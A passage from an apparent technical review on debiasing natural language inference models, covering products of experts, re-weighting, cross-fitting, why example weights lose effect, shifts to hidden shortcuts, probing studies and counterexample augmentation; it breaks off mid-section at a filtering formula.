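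These experiments used ordinary training, so they do not measure how many counterexamples a product of experts or re-weighting needs. There is still a strong argument that their results extend to these methods. Both methods work by giving more influence to counterexamples already in the training set, and in the experiments with a planted token, a product of experts helped less as counterexamples became rarer.

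A few-shot sample may, by chance, contain no counterexamples. A random sample of 1,536 MNLI pairs has about a 36% chance of containing no counterexample to the overlap shortcut, based on McCoy and colleagues' count of the counterexamples in MNLI, or about 6% based on Tu and colleagues' higher count.

When a sample contains a single counterexample, the whole correction from re-weighting depends on one pair of sentences. A network with 110 million parameters could fit that pair by associating an unusual word in it with *contradiction*, without learning anything about word order. A larger weight would then only make the network memorise the pair sooner. Tu and colleagues did not see such overfitting with BERT on all of MNLI, and they did not determine why pretrained models avoid it.

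### A biased model that memorises

A product of experts and re-weighting both use the biased model's errors to find counterexamples. In most of the work described so far, the biased model makes predictions on the same examples it trained on, so it makes no errors if it has memorised them.

Suppose the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on all 1,000 examples, including the 100 counterexamples. Re-weighting then gives every example a weight of 0.01. Dividing by the average weight makes every weight 1, which is ordinary training, so the main model learns the shortcut. With a product of experts, when the main model gives each of the three labels a probability of one third, the gradient on the correct label's score has size 0.01, compared with 0.67 in ordinary training.

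The main model can still learn when its gradients are tiny, because Adam, the optimiser that most of these experiments use, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Uniformly small gradients can therefore move the model at nearly the usual speed. Small differences in how thoroughly the biased model memorised each example would then determine what the main model learns.

The risk of memorisation depends on the biased model. Clark and colleagues warn in a footnote about overfitting, but add that their biased models are usually simple enough to avoid it. Their classifier with five overlap features is one example. A hypothesis-only BERT, by contrast, can memorise 1,000 sentence pairs because almost every hypothesis is unique.

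Evidence of memorisation comes mainly from work on images. In *Echoes* (2023), biased classifiers trained on pictures of faces and cars fitted more of the counterexamples as training went on, until their errors no longer separated the counterexamples from the other examples. *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment* (2021) describes the same problem when an example's score is one minus the biased model's probability for the correct label. Large networks tend to memorise everything, so real counterexamples get low scores too.

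Stopping the biased model early is the obvious remedy, but without labels for the shortcut, nobody can build a validation set that shows when the model starts to fit the counterexamples. *Echoes* also points out that a biased model stopped too soon still makes mistakes on examples that fit the shortcut. These examples are so numerous that even a low error rate would cause many to be mistaken for counterexamples. If the model misclassified 5% of the 900 shortcut examples, 45 of them would join the 100 real counterexamples.

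The closest evidence for language is the test by Sanh and colleagues, described earlier, in which the main model collapsed when the biased model was too large. But that biased model had 392,702 training examples and still made confident errors, which taught the main model the reverse of the shortcut. A biased model that completely memorises a small training set should cause a different failure, and nobody seems to have measured this for a product of experts on language data.

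### Cross-fitting

Statisticians have a standard remedy for models that make predictions on their own training data, called cross-fitting. It ensures that each example's prediction comes from a model that never trained on that example. Applied to a biased model and 1,000 training examples, it would work as follows:

1. Split the examples at random into five groups, or folds, of 200.
2. Train a biased model on four of the folds, and record its probabilities for the examples in the fifth.
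3. Do the same for each of the other four folds, training a new biased model each time.
4. Train the main model on all 1,000 examples, using the recorded probabilities as $b$.

Suppose the word "trombone" occurs in only one hypothesis, which is labelled *neutral*. A flexible biased model trained on that hypothesis can learn to associate "trombone" with *neutral* and predict the label with near certainty. With cross-fitting, the prediction comes from a model trained without that hypothesis, so it has to rely on patterns that recur in other examples, such as negation. Debiasing is meant to correct for these recurring patterns.

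Cross-fitting is practical for small datasets because the extra training runs take little compute. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026), which applies it to estimating treatment effects, uses ten folds for 200 observations and five for sets of 1,000 to 5,000. Related examples should stay in the same fold. *Lightning OPD 2.0* (2026), a method for training one reasoning model on feedback from another, keeps all responses to the same prompt together. The equivalent for SNLI and MNLI would be to keep together the three hypotheses written for each premise.

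Other methods already use part of this idea. Utama and colleagues' shallow model, for example, predicts on examples outside the small sample it trained on. *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) trains two copies of a classifier, each on a random half of the data. During training, each copy imitates the other's confident mistakes on examples the other did not train on, which strengthens the imitating copy's reliance on the shortcut. The mistakes of both copies then determine which examples count as counterexamples. The procedure takes about as long as one ordinary training run.

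Cross-fitting prevents memorisation but does not guarantee that the biased model has learned only shortcuts. *Lightning OPD 2.0* notes the same limit in its own use of cross-fitting, which predicts recurring disagreements between two models but cannot by itself show that they are stylistic. If the biased model receives the full input and shares the main model's architecture, its held-out predictions on a small dataset will also reflect whatever it has learned of the real task. Cross-fitting therefore suits biased models with restricted inputs, such as a hypothesis-only model. It also cannot help with shortcuts too rare to appear in several folds.

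### Weights that lose their effect

Re-weighting is a form of importance weighting, an older statistical technique that weights examples to make one dataset resemble another. A simple model that cannot fit all its data has to make errors somewhere, and the weights determine where. A large network can fit every training example, so it has no such trade-off.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 pictures, using 17 weightings that ranged from 256 to 1 in favour of one label to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weighting strongly affected how often the network answered "dog", but after 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relation between the two. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test picture, compared with 78% of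 models that had the same weighting but different random starting points. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the first uses majority votes over nine runs, which are steadier than single runs.

They repeated the experiment with BERT-base on the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, which has a few thousand sentence pairs. The effect of the weights faded there too, but with the more extreme weights, the share of pairs labeled *paraphrase* took over 100 passes through the data to settle, compared with the usual three or four passes for fine-tuning BERT. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication on artificial data and images, also found a strong early effect that later disappeared.

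Once a network trained with cross-entropy loss classifies every training example correctly, it can always lower the loss further by making its scores larger. The examples closest to the decision boundary then account for most of the remaining loss. In linear models, the boundary moves towards the position farthest from the nearest examples on both sides, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights.

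Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove a broader version. "ERM" stands for empirical risk minimisation, the technical name for ordinary training. Their result covers fixed weights and weights that change during training. The simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than examples and a squared-error loss, where each training step changes the parameters $\theta$ as follows:

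$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)}\, x_i \left(f^{(t)}(x_i) - y_i\right)$$

Here $q_i^{(t)}$ is the weight of example $i$ at step $t$, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $f^{(t)}(x_i)$ is the current prediction. Every step changes the parameters by a linear combination of the training inputs $x_i$. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one set of parameters reachable by such steps fits all $n$ examples. The weights affect the path to that solution and how fast training approaches it, but they don't change the solution.

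Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks, whose predictions differ from those of an ordinarily trained network by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the width grows. For classification with the logistic loss, they prove it for linear models, and for wide networks only when training includes some regularisation. The results rest on several conditions:

- The model is linear, or a very wide, fully connected network.
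- The weights settle at values above zero.
- Training continues until the model fits the data almost perfectly, with no early stopping.
- Any regularisation is too weak to lower accuracy on the training data noticeably.

BERT is neither linear nor fully connected in this sense, so the theorems do not apply to it directly. Byrd and Lipton's experiment is better evidence about BERT. However, they weighted examples only by label, whereas a debiasing method gives different weights to examples with the same label.

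### Does the same problem affect a product of experts?

A product of experts adds the biased model's log-probabilities to the main model's scores, so it may seem to escape a result about weights. Late in training, however, it becomes a form of re-weighting. With two labels, let $m$ be the main model's score in favour of the correct label and $w$ the biased model's. When $m + w$ is large, the loss is approximately

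$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(m+w)}\right) \approx e^{-w}\, e^{-m}$$

In ordinary training an example's loss would be $e^{-m}$, so the biased model only multiplies it by the constant $e^{-w}$. This constant is 1/9 if the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 9 if it gives it 0.1. Zhai and colleagues likewise conclude that additive corrections in general affect how training proceeds but not which solution it approaches. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) also finds that additive corrections can help early in training, but that only corrections that multiply the scores matter after the network fits all its data.

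This is consistent with the finding by Liu and colleagues, reported earlier, that an additive correction worked better than re-weighting, because real training stops long before the limit the theory describes, and the two methods can behave very differently before then.

### Early stopping, regularisation and other losses

The simplest response to the theory is to stop training while the weights still matter. Most debiasing experiments on MNLI do this unintentionally, because they train BERT for only a few passes over the data. The weights also need to stay unequal until training ends. When Utama and colleagues gradually evened out the weights while training on QQP, accuracy on PAWS fell as the final weights became more equal. With fully equal final weights, accuracy returned to the level of ordinary training.

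However, Tu and colleagues' experiments showed that models learn counterexamples slowly, so early stopping may end training before the model has learned them. Larger weights might speed up this learning, and *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) analyses how weights change the speed of convergence in linear models. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping helps on some easy tasks, but they cite large comparisons on realistic data in which methods of this kind did not clearly beat ordinary training, even with early stopping.

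Regularisation can also preserve the effect of the weights, because it stops the scores from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored part of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. The drawback is that the strength of the debiasing then depends on a setting unrelated to the shortcut. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) repeats this concern.

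Zhai and colleagues prove that for wide networks the penalty must be strong enough to noticeably worsen the model's fit to its training data. They illustrate this with a linear model trained on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. With a weak penalty, the weighted and unweighted models converged to the same solution, but with a penalty 100 times as strong they did not. Their penalty grows with the distance from the starting parameters, like the one that recovered part of RoBERTa's lost accuracy on HANS in few-shot fine-tuning. That experiment used no example weighting, so it is unclear whether the penalty and weighting would work well together.

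A third reply is to change the loss. Late in training, multiplying an example's cross-entropy loss by 16 has the same effect as lowering its score by $\log 16$, or about 2.8, which becomes negligible as scores grow. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes a loss that falls more slowly, in proportion to $1/z^{\alpha}$ for a large score $z$. With $\alpha = 2$, multiplying that loss by 16 is the same as dividing the score by 4, an effect that does not fade as scores grow. The weights therefore keep influencing the solution even in models that fit all their training data.

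Deleting examples also has a lasting effect, because it changes which examples the model has to fit. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, removing pictures of one animal changed the network's answers, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. They suggest deletion as an alternative to weighting for large training sets. With a small training set, deletion would discard data the model needs.

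In theory, example weights could plausibly lose their effect during few-shot fine-tuning, but this has not been tested directly. A large model can fit 1,000 examples within a few passes, and few-shot training often runs for dozens. But Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of the weights starts to fade only long after the network fits its training data perfectly, so a typical run might end while the weights still matter.

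### Which easy examples could stay?

If the loss of usable data is a large part of the problem, one response is to keep more of the easy examples. Clark and colleagues would ideally have the main model solve those examples without the shortcut instead of ignoring them, but they suspect that this would require controlling how the model reaches each answer. Amirkhani and Pilehvar object to down-weighting, as described earlier, because BERT often solves easy examples without the shortcut already.

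They looked at examples that both the biased and the main model classify correctly. For each word, they measured how much removing it changed the score of the correct label. They then used the similarity between the two models' lists of score changes for each example to judge whether the models relied on the same words. To check this measure, two people judged 1,000 examples by hand, and their judgements agreed closely with it.

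In one MNLI pair, the biased model predicted contradiction mostly because of "never" in the hypothesis. The main model also used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis, which together are real evidence of a contradiction. The models relied on different words in about a third of examples in every comparison except TinyBERT on FEVER, where the share was close to half. These differences were most common when the evidence supported the claim and least common when it refuted it, so Amirkhani and Pilehvar suggest that the weights should also depend on the label.

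In the example with 1,000 training examples, restoring a third of the 900 easy ones to full weight would raise the effective sample size from about 345 to about 522. But the counterexamples' share of the total weight would fall from 51% to 21%, weakening the correction for the shortcut. The value of this trade depends on whether the restored examples teach the task. Amirkhani and Pilehvar acknowledge that a main model that relies on different words could be using a different shortcut.

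Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, turned the observation into a training method. For each example, they compute how strongly each word affects the biased model's prediction and the main model's, using gradients instead of removing words. The similarity $\rho$ of the two results, between 0 and 1, decides how to mix the product-of-experts loss with the ordinary loss:

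$$L = \rho^{*}\, L_{\text{PoE}} + \alpha\,(1 - \rho^{*})\, L_{\text{CE}}, \qquad \rho^{*} = \rho^{\,\hat{p}_y^{\,\beta}}$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the main model's ordinary cross-entropy, $\hat{p}_y$ is the combined probability of the correct label, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings. If the combined prediction is right, $\rho^{*}$ is close to $\rho$, so an example on which the two models rely on different words gets mostly the ordinary loss. If the combined prediction is badly wrong, the exponent is close to zero and $\rho^{*}$ is close to one, so a counterexample still gets mostly the product-of-experts loss even when the models rely on different words.

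In the earlier worked example, suppose that $\rho = 0.5$ and both settings are 1, as they were for MNLI. If we treat $\rho^{*}$ as a constant, the push on the easy example rises from 0.04 to about 0.21, while the push on the counterexample falls only from 0.90 to about 0.87. The method restores about half of the ordinary training signal on the easy example and keeps almost all of the correction on the counterexample.

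Modarressi and colleagues compared it with earlier methods using results from rerunning the published code, because these differed significantly from the reported results. The table shows the average accuracy of BERT-base over six runs, in percent.

| Training method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 56.5 |
| Product of experts, jointly trained biased model | 84.1 | 63.6 | 84.4 | 64.3 |
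| Product of experts, TinyBERT | 81.1 | 68.0 | 80.1 | 62.7 |
| TinyBERT product plus ordinary loss | 83.3 | 66.6 | 85.3 | 62.6 |
| Mixing by word similarity | 82.8 | 68.1 | 85.5 | 67.0 |

The new method does as well as the plain product with TinyBERT on HANS and loses 1.7 points less on MNLI. It scores highest on FEVER-Symmetric, but part of the gain comes from replacing TinyBERT with a claim-only biased model. With the claim-only model and a fixed mixture of the two losses, accuracy was 65.2%. The similarity measure added 1.8 points, but the standard deviations were about 2 points in both conditions, so the evidence that it helps there is weak.

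These results all come from the full MNLI and FEVER training sets. On a small set, the method could recover some of the signal from the easy examples, but it would still depend on the counterexamples in the sample and on a biased model that has not memorised them. Its two hyperparameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, would also be hard to choose. Modarressi and colleagues tried six values of $\alpha$ and four of $\beta$, and found that scores varied so much that any tuning required several runs per combination.

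## Does a debiased model learn the task or move to another shortcut?

Debiasing makes one shortcut useless to the main model. The model is then supposed to learn the task, but it could instead lower its training loss with a different shortcut that the biased model does not capture. The derivation from Bayes' rule allows for this, because the features the main model can still use include any other shortcut.

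This is hard to check on natural data, because nobody has a complete list of MNLI's shortcuts.

### Six tasks with a hidden shortcut

Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, avoided the difficulty by building six two-label datasets in which they controlled the clues. Each contains a feature that determines the label, a shortcut that the debiasing method targets, and a hidden shortcut that the biased model knows nothing about. Three of the tasks use pairs of ten-number sequences:

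- Greater Number: is the first number of sequence 1 larger than the first number of sequence 2?
- Sum Numbers: do the first five numbers of sequence 1 add up to more than those of sequence 2?
- Factorization: is the sum of the first five numbers in either sequence divisible by 7, 11 or 13?

The other three use sentence pairs. The model must decide whether two words are synonyms or antonyms in Lexical Inference, whether a statement full of "and" and "or" follows from a list of people in Logical Inference, and who a pronoun refers to in Commonsense Inference.

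The targeted shortcut is always a single word or number. In the number tasks, a "1" in the input goes with the positive label and a "2" with the negative one. The hidden shortcut is a match between the two inputs. For example, the label is positive if both sequences end in the same number. In Lexical Inference, the targeted shortcut is "like" in place of "hate", and the hidden one is the same opening phrase in both sentences, such as "What we think". Both indicate entailment.

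They trained BERT on 2,080 to 20,000 examples per task and averaged the results over five runs. Reliance on a shortcut is the fraction of predictions that match the label the shortcut points to, measured on test data where the shortcut is unrelated to the correct label. A value of 0.5 means the shortcut has no influence, and 1 means it determines every prediction. Each cell below gives reliance on the hidden shortcut, then accuracy in percent on test data without either shortcut.

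| Task | Ordinary | Re-weighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater Number | 0.534 / 94.5 | 0.590 / 94.0 | 0.603 / 94.0 | 0.587 / 85.5 |
| Sum Numbers | 0.606 / 83.0 | 0.904 / 80.1 | 0.627 / 80.8 | 0.563 / 76.8 |
| Factorization | 0.687 / 49.9 | 0.995 / 49.9 | 0.992 / 50.0 | 0.760 / 49.9 |
| Lexical Inference | 0.750 / 67.6 | 0.999 / 67.1 | 1.000 / 70.1 | 0.825 / 66.6 |
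| Logical Inference | 0.637 / 100.0 | 0.904 / 99.7 | 0.746 / 93.8 | 0.627 / 99.1 |
| Commonsense Inference | 0.727 / 50.2 | 1.000 / 51.1 | 1.000 / 50.6 | 0.652 / 49.8 |

Re-weighting and the product of experts both removed the targeted shortcut, with reliance on it falling from between 0.85 and 0.99 after ordinary training to about 0.5. But measuring only the targeted shortcut can miss a move to another one. On Sum Numbers, re-weighting also raised reliance on the hidden shortcut from 0.606 to 0.904, and accuracy on the unbiased data fell by three points.

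Debiasing did not always move the model to another shortcut. The product of experts hardly changed reliance on the hidden shortcut in Sum Numbers. Confidence regularisation lowered it slightly on Sum Numbers, Logical Inference and Commonsense Inference, although on Commonsense Inference the model still followed the targeted shortcut in 68% of predictions. Ravichander and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that debiasing "consistently" increases reliance on the hidden shortcut. The pattern is strong for re-weighting and for tasks that BERT cannot learn. On Factorization and Commonsense Inference, where accuracy stayed at chance, both re-weighting and the product of experts made models follow the hidden shortcut in almost every prediction.

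These numbers could arise even if debiasing taught the model nothing more about the hidden shortcut. An ordinarily trained model may have learned both shortcuts and followed the targeted one whenever they disagreed. Removing the targeted shortcut would then make the model's predictions depend on the hidden one.

### Debiasing when no other shortcut exists

Ravichander and colleagues then removed the hidden shortcut from the data, so that a debiased model had only the real task left to learn. On Greater Number, accuracy on unbiased data rose from 86.7% to 95.5% with re-weighting and to 95.2% with the product of experts. On the other five tasks, no method gained more than 2.5 points, and some lowered accuracy substantially. The product of experts lowered it from 85.3% to 69.8% on Sum Numbers, and re-weighting lowered it from 99.9% to 90.0% on Logical Inference. Accuracy on Factorization and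 Commonsense Inference stayed close to 50%.

They conclude that debiasing can help when the model is able to learn the task but takes a shortcut instead, and that it cannot make a task learnable. They ranked the tasks' difficulty by description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the inputs, using a model that learns from the labels as they arrive. With two equally common labels, guessing takes one bit per label. Factorization took 16,426 bits for about 16,400 labels, so the model did no better than guessing.

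Logical Inference labels also took about one bit each to encode, although BERT gets almost every example right after training on 20,000. This is probably because the description length for the sentence tasks was computed from only 476 examples. A task can apparently be too hard to learn from a few hundred examples but easy to learn from 20,000, so removing a shortcut from a small dataset may not leave the task as the next easiest thing to learn.

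The main experiments used BERT. Ravichander and colleagues repeated the three sentence tasks with DeBERTa-large, a newer and larger model, and found largely the same behaviour.

### Why removing one shortcut can expose another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found the same thing in image classifiers, where reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others. Similarly, *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) examined four techniques for reducing social stereotypes in ten large language models and found that reducing one kind of stereotype could make others worse.

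In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) worked out when removing one shortcut leaves a model misled by another, using a simple linear model where each clue multiplies the odds of a label. Suppose that in one example the legitimate evidence favours the correct label by 4 to 1, shortcut A favours it by 9 to 1, and shortcut B favours the wrong label by 6 to 1. Together they give odds of 6 to 1 for the correct label. Without A's accidental support, the odds are 6 to 4 against the correct label, and the model gets the example wrong.

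On an example where both shortcuts mislead, the odds against the correct label are 13.5 to 1 with A and 1.5 to 1 without it. The model is wrong either way, but it is closer to being right without A. Alavi proves that, in general, removing a shortcut from the linear model can lower accuracy on some groups of examples but never on the worst group.

In a test on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark, removing the background shortcut lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%. Alavi removes shortcuts by editing the inputs so that the shortcut becomes random. The guarantee therefore applies to a product of experts only as far as the product removes the shortcut cleanly, and the cases of over-correction showed that it often does not.

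### Can the shortcut still be read from inside the model?

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, looked at the model's internal representations instead of its predictions. They used probing, which works as follows:

1. Train a model on MNLI, SNLI or FEVER, with or without debiasing, and freeze it.
2. Feed it sentence pairs, and record the list of numbers that it passes to its output layer for each pair.
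3. Train a linear classifier, the probe, to tell from those numbers whether the pair has a shortcut feature, such as a hypothesis made up entirely of premise words. Half of the pairs have the feature.
4. Measure how easily the probe learns this, using description length.

They report the result as compression, the number of bits needed when guessing divided by the actual description length. With 10,000 pairs, guessing takes 10,000 bits, so a compression of 4 means the probe needed only 2,500. Higher compression means the feature is easier to read. The table shows results for word overlap in BERT models trained on MNLI, next to their accuracy on the lexical overlap non-entailments in HANS.

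| Model | Compression | HANS accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9 |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT | 3.6 | 63.5 |
| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 53.2 |
| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made word overlap easier to extract from the model's representations, and every debiasing method made it easier still. Strengthening debiased focal loss by raising its exponent from 1 to 4 also raised the compression, meaning that a probe could extract overlap more easily.

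Mendelson and Belinkov report a positive correlation between robustness and the readability of the shortcut in six of seven comparisons across datasets and shortcuts, with values from 0.29 to 0.76. The exception was negation on MNLI, at −0.26. Each correlation rests on only six to eight models, so it would have to exceed roughly 0.71 to 0.81 to be statistically significant, and none does. On SNLI, two methods also improved accuracy on HANS while making overlap slightly harder to read. There is good evidence that debiasing usually leaves the shortcut readable and often makes it more so, but weaker evidence that the shortcut is most readable in the most robust models.

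The main objection is that a model need not use everything a probe can read from it. To handle overlapping sentences more cautiously, a model must first detect the overlap. A product of experts may even encourage this, since the main model can lower the combined loss by detecting where the biased model is likely to be wrong. Mendelson and Belinkov accept that readable shortcuts are not necessarily harmful. On MNLI, they found that negation became easier to read from some debiased models that did no better on the hard subset. Ravichander and colleagues chose to measure predictions because a model may not use the information a probe can read.

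The probing results rule out the explanation that debiasing works by removing the shortcut from the representation, but they don't show whether debiased models rely on shortcuts. Mendelson and Belinkov also probed for nine general linguistic properties, such as the tense of the main verb and the number of the subject. Debiased models encoded these about as well as ordinary fine-tuned models, so there was no sign of a broad gain in linguistic knowledge that could explain their better scores on HANS.

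### Removing several shortcuts at once

If a model can move from one shortcut to another, the obvious remedy is to target all the known shortcuts. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, tried this on MNLI with BERT-base and three biased models. One used word overlap, one used only the hypothesis, and one used only the lengths of the two sentences. They tested every main model on a wide range of challenge sets and four general NLI datasets.

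They combined the three biased models by multiplying all their probabilities with the main model's, by multiplying each example's three weights together, or by training three re-weighted models separately and combining their predictions at test time. The table shows accuracy in percent for the products of experts and the separately trained models. One of the four general datasets uses a score other than accuracy, which is included in the average.

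| Test set | Ordinary | Overlap | Hypothesis-only | Length | All three in one product | Three separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 71.0 | 63.8 | 59.5 | 61.5 | 72.5 |
| Hard SNLI | 72.2 | 71.4 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 71.3 | 72.6 |
| Hard MNLI (surface patterns) | 73.9 | 70.1 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 70.4 | 73.9 |
| Four general datasets, average | 58.0 | 56.6 | 56.7 | 57.5 | 55.9 | 58.1 |
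| MNLI | 83.5 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 84.5 |

Debiasing against overlap raised the HANS score by 7.2 points and lowered the score on hard MNLI by 3.8. This would be expected if the model had shifted from relying on overlap towards relying on give-away words in the hypothesis, though the table does not establish the cause. Combining all three biased models in one product gave a lower HANS score than the ordinary model's, and multiplying the weights gave a still lower score of 54.6%.

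The three separate models did best, but they need three times as much compute to run. Combining several models also tends to raise accuracy even without debiasing, and the comparison doesn't include an ensemble of three ordinary BERTs, which would show how much of the gain comes from combining models.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had more success. Their joint product of experts uses the same formula as Liu and colleagues' single product, combining a hypothesis-only biased model with one based on overlap and syntax. As reported earlier, it kept most of the benefit of correcting for each bias alone. Their joint version of debiased focal loss did too, with gains of 0.8 points on hard MNLI and 7.2 on HANS. They had expected some loss because both corrections depend on the same training examples.

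Nobody has isolated why the two results differ, but the length model is a likely cause. It predicts the label only six points better than always choosing the most frequent one, and debiasing against it alone lowered the HANS score by 4 to 7 points. A hypothesis-only model can also use the hypothesis's length, so a product that includes both may count the same clue twice and overcorrect. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used only two biased models, which relied on fairly different information, and trained them together with the main model.

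The joint method therefore works for at least one pair of shortcuts. But Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested it on challenge sets for the same two shortcuts, so their results cannot show whether the model moved to a third. *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021), in contrast, concludes that methods told which biases to remove cannot handle several sources of bias.

### What a higher challenge-set score proves

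A higher score on HANS is good evidence that a model follows the overlap shortcut less often, provided it has not just started to answer *non-entailment* more. It is much weaker evidence that the model understands sentences better. In the Factorization results, for example, re-weighting cut reliance on the targeted shortcut from 0.979 to 0.501, but accuracy on the task stayed at 49.9%.

Tests not designed around the targeted shortcut give better evidence, and their results are mixed. A product of experts did much better than ordinary training on WANLI but not noticeably better on entailments with low word overlap. Every method Liu and colleagues tried that targets a single shortcut lowered the average score on the four general datasets, by 0.1 to 1.4 points.

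It is also unclear whether current large language models, without any debiasing, have learned the task or rely on shortcuts. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, wrote NLI pairs in which several cues, such as high overlap and a short hypothesis, all suggest entailment. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, scored 76.2% on HANS, 68.6% on pairs with three cues and 53.2% on pairs with five. GPT-5.1, allowed to reason before answering, fell from 87.9% with three cues to 57.1% with five.

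The comparison with HANS is misleading, because guessing is right 50% of the time on HANS and 33% of the time on the new pairs. The drop in accuracy from three cues to five is more informative, but part of it may come from debatable labels. A third of the pairs are labeled *neutral*, and in the five-cue set the only reason for that label is that the premise gives a unisex name and the hypothesis says "he". Many people would assume that "he" refers to the person just named and answer *entailment*.

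### Why the worry grows with few examples

A small dataset contains few counterexamples to any shortcut, including hidden ones. Suppose two independent shortcuts apply to every example and each is wrong 10% of the time. If a debiasing method perfectly removes one, the other still gives the right answer on 90% of the examples the first gets wrong. Only 1% of the data contradicts both shortcuts and so forces the model to use something else. That is about 15 examples in a dataset of 1,536, and a dataset of 48 will more likely than not contain none.

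Small samples also create new shortcuts. If a word has nothing to do with the label and appears in three hypotheses, there is a one in nine chance that all three have the same label. If it appears in thirty, this almost never happens. A sample of 48 pairs will contain many words that occur two or three times, and no list of known artifacts would include these accidental patterns.

This is an inference from arithmetic, and the experiments test only part of it. Ravichander and colleagues varied the training set for Lexical Inference from the full 2,808 pairs down to one sixty-fourth, or about 44. This is a rare direct comparison of debiasing methods across training-set sizes, though on an artificial task. Product of experts and re-weighting both became more effective as the data grew, which they take to mean that debiased models get better at ignoring the biased features. They also plotted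 reliance on the hidden shortcut at each size but drew no conclusion from it, and they left few-shot learning to future work.

In their experiments with wrong labels, models trained with re-weighting or the product of experts also relied more on the hidden shortcut as the share of mislabelled examples rose from 10% to 50%. Mislabelled examples make the task itself harder to learn, much as having fewer examples does, so models trained on small datasets could plausibly shift towards the shortcut too.

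More data would not fully settle the matter either. Alavi points to an earlier proof that two causal explanations can fit the same training distribution but imply that different features will stay reliable elsewhere. Someone has to supply that knowledge from outside the data, for example by naming a shortcut, editing examples or choosing a second dataset built differently.

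## What works better with few examples, and what is done with large language models?

A small biased dataset usually lacks counterexamples to the bias, and neither a product of experts nor re-weighting can add them. Other methods either add the missing examples or change less of the model and so need fewer. These methods differ mainly in what the user must provide.

| Remedy | Must the user know the shortcut? | Extra data | Extra training |
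|---|---|---|---|
| Writing counterexamples from templates | Yes | 30,000 pairs in the main test | None beyond the usual run |
| Generating and filtering new pairs | Yes, as a list of features | Hundreds of thousands of pairs | A text generator and a filter model |
| Editing examples so that the label changes | No | Hundreds of edits or more | None beyond the usual run |
| Retraining the last layer | Yes | A small balanced set | One layer |
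| Mixing the representations of examples | No | None | Usually a small biased model |
| Trimming the weight change | Only to choose how much to trim | A balanced set for that choice | None |

### Counterexamples from templates

McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs from the same thirty templates as HANS, none of them identical to a HANS pair, and added them to MNLI. The new pairs enlarged the training set by about 8% but raised the number of counterexamples to the overlap shortcut from a few hundred to more than 15,000. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy changed only from 84.1% to 84.4%. Two of the older models also improved on HANS but lost 3.1 and 6.4 points on MNLI.

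A model could score highly here by memorising the templates, so McCoy and colleagues also withheld some templates from training and tested on those. BERT often did well on them, including pairs whose label depends on an opening adverb such as "certainly" or "probably". But it scored 0% on passive premises that entail their hypothesis, such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor", which entails "The actor advised the lawyer". The training data still contained passives that were not entailments, and BERT had probably learned a new shortcut from these one-sided counterexamples, namely that a passive premise never entails its hypothesis.

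The added pairs also improved performance outside HANS, on a set of comparative sentences such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". The gain was large for short sentences and modest for long ones.

McCoy and colleagues left open how many counterexamples a model needs. Matching their proportion in a training set of 1,000 pairs would take only about 76, or two or three per template. Someone who knows the shortcut could write these in an afternoon, but the absolute number may matter rather than the proportion.

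### Generated and filtered data

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, had a language model write the new examples. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on SNLI or MNLI to produce a premise, a label and a hypothesis, in that order. A second model, trained on the original data, discarded pairs when it had little confidence in their label. They then removed pairs with features that predict the label too well, measured by

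$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - 1/3}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} / n}}$$

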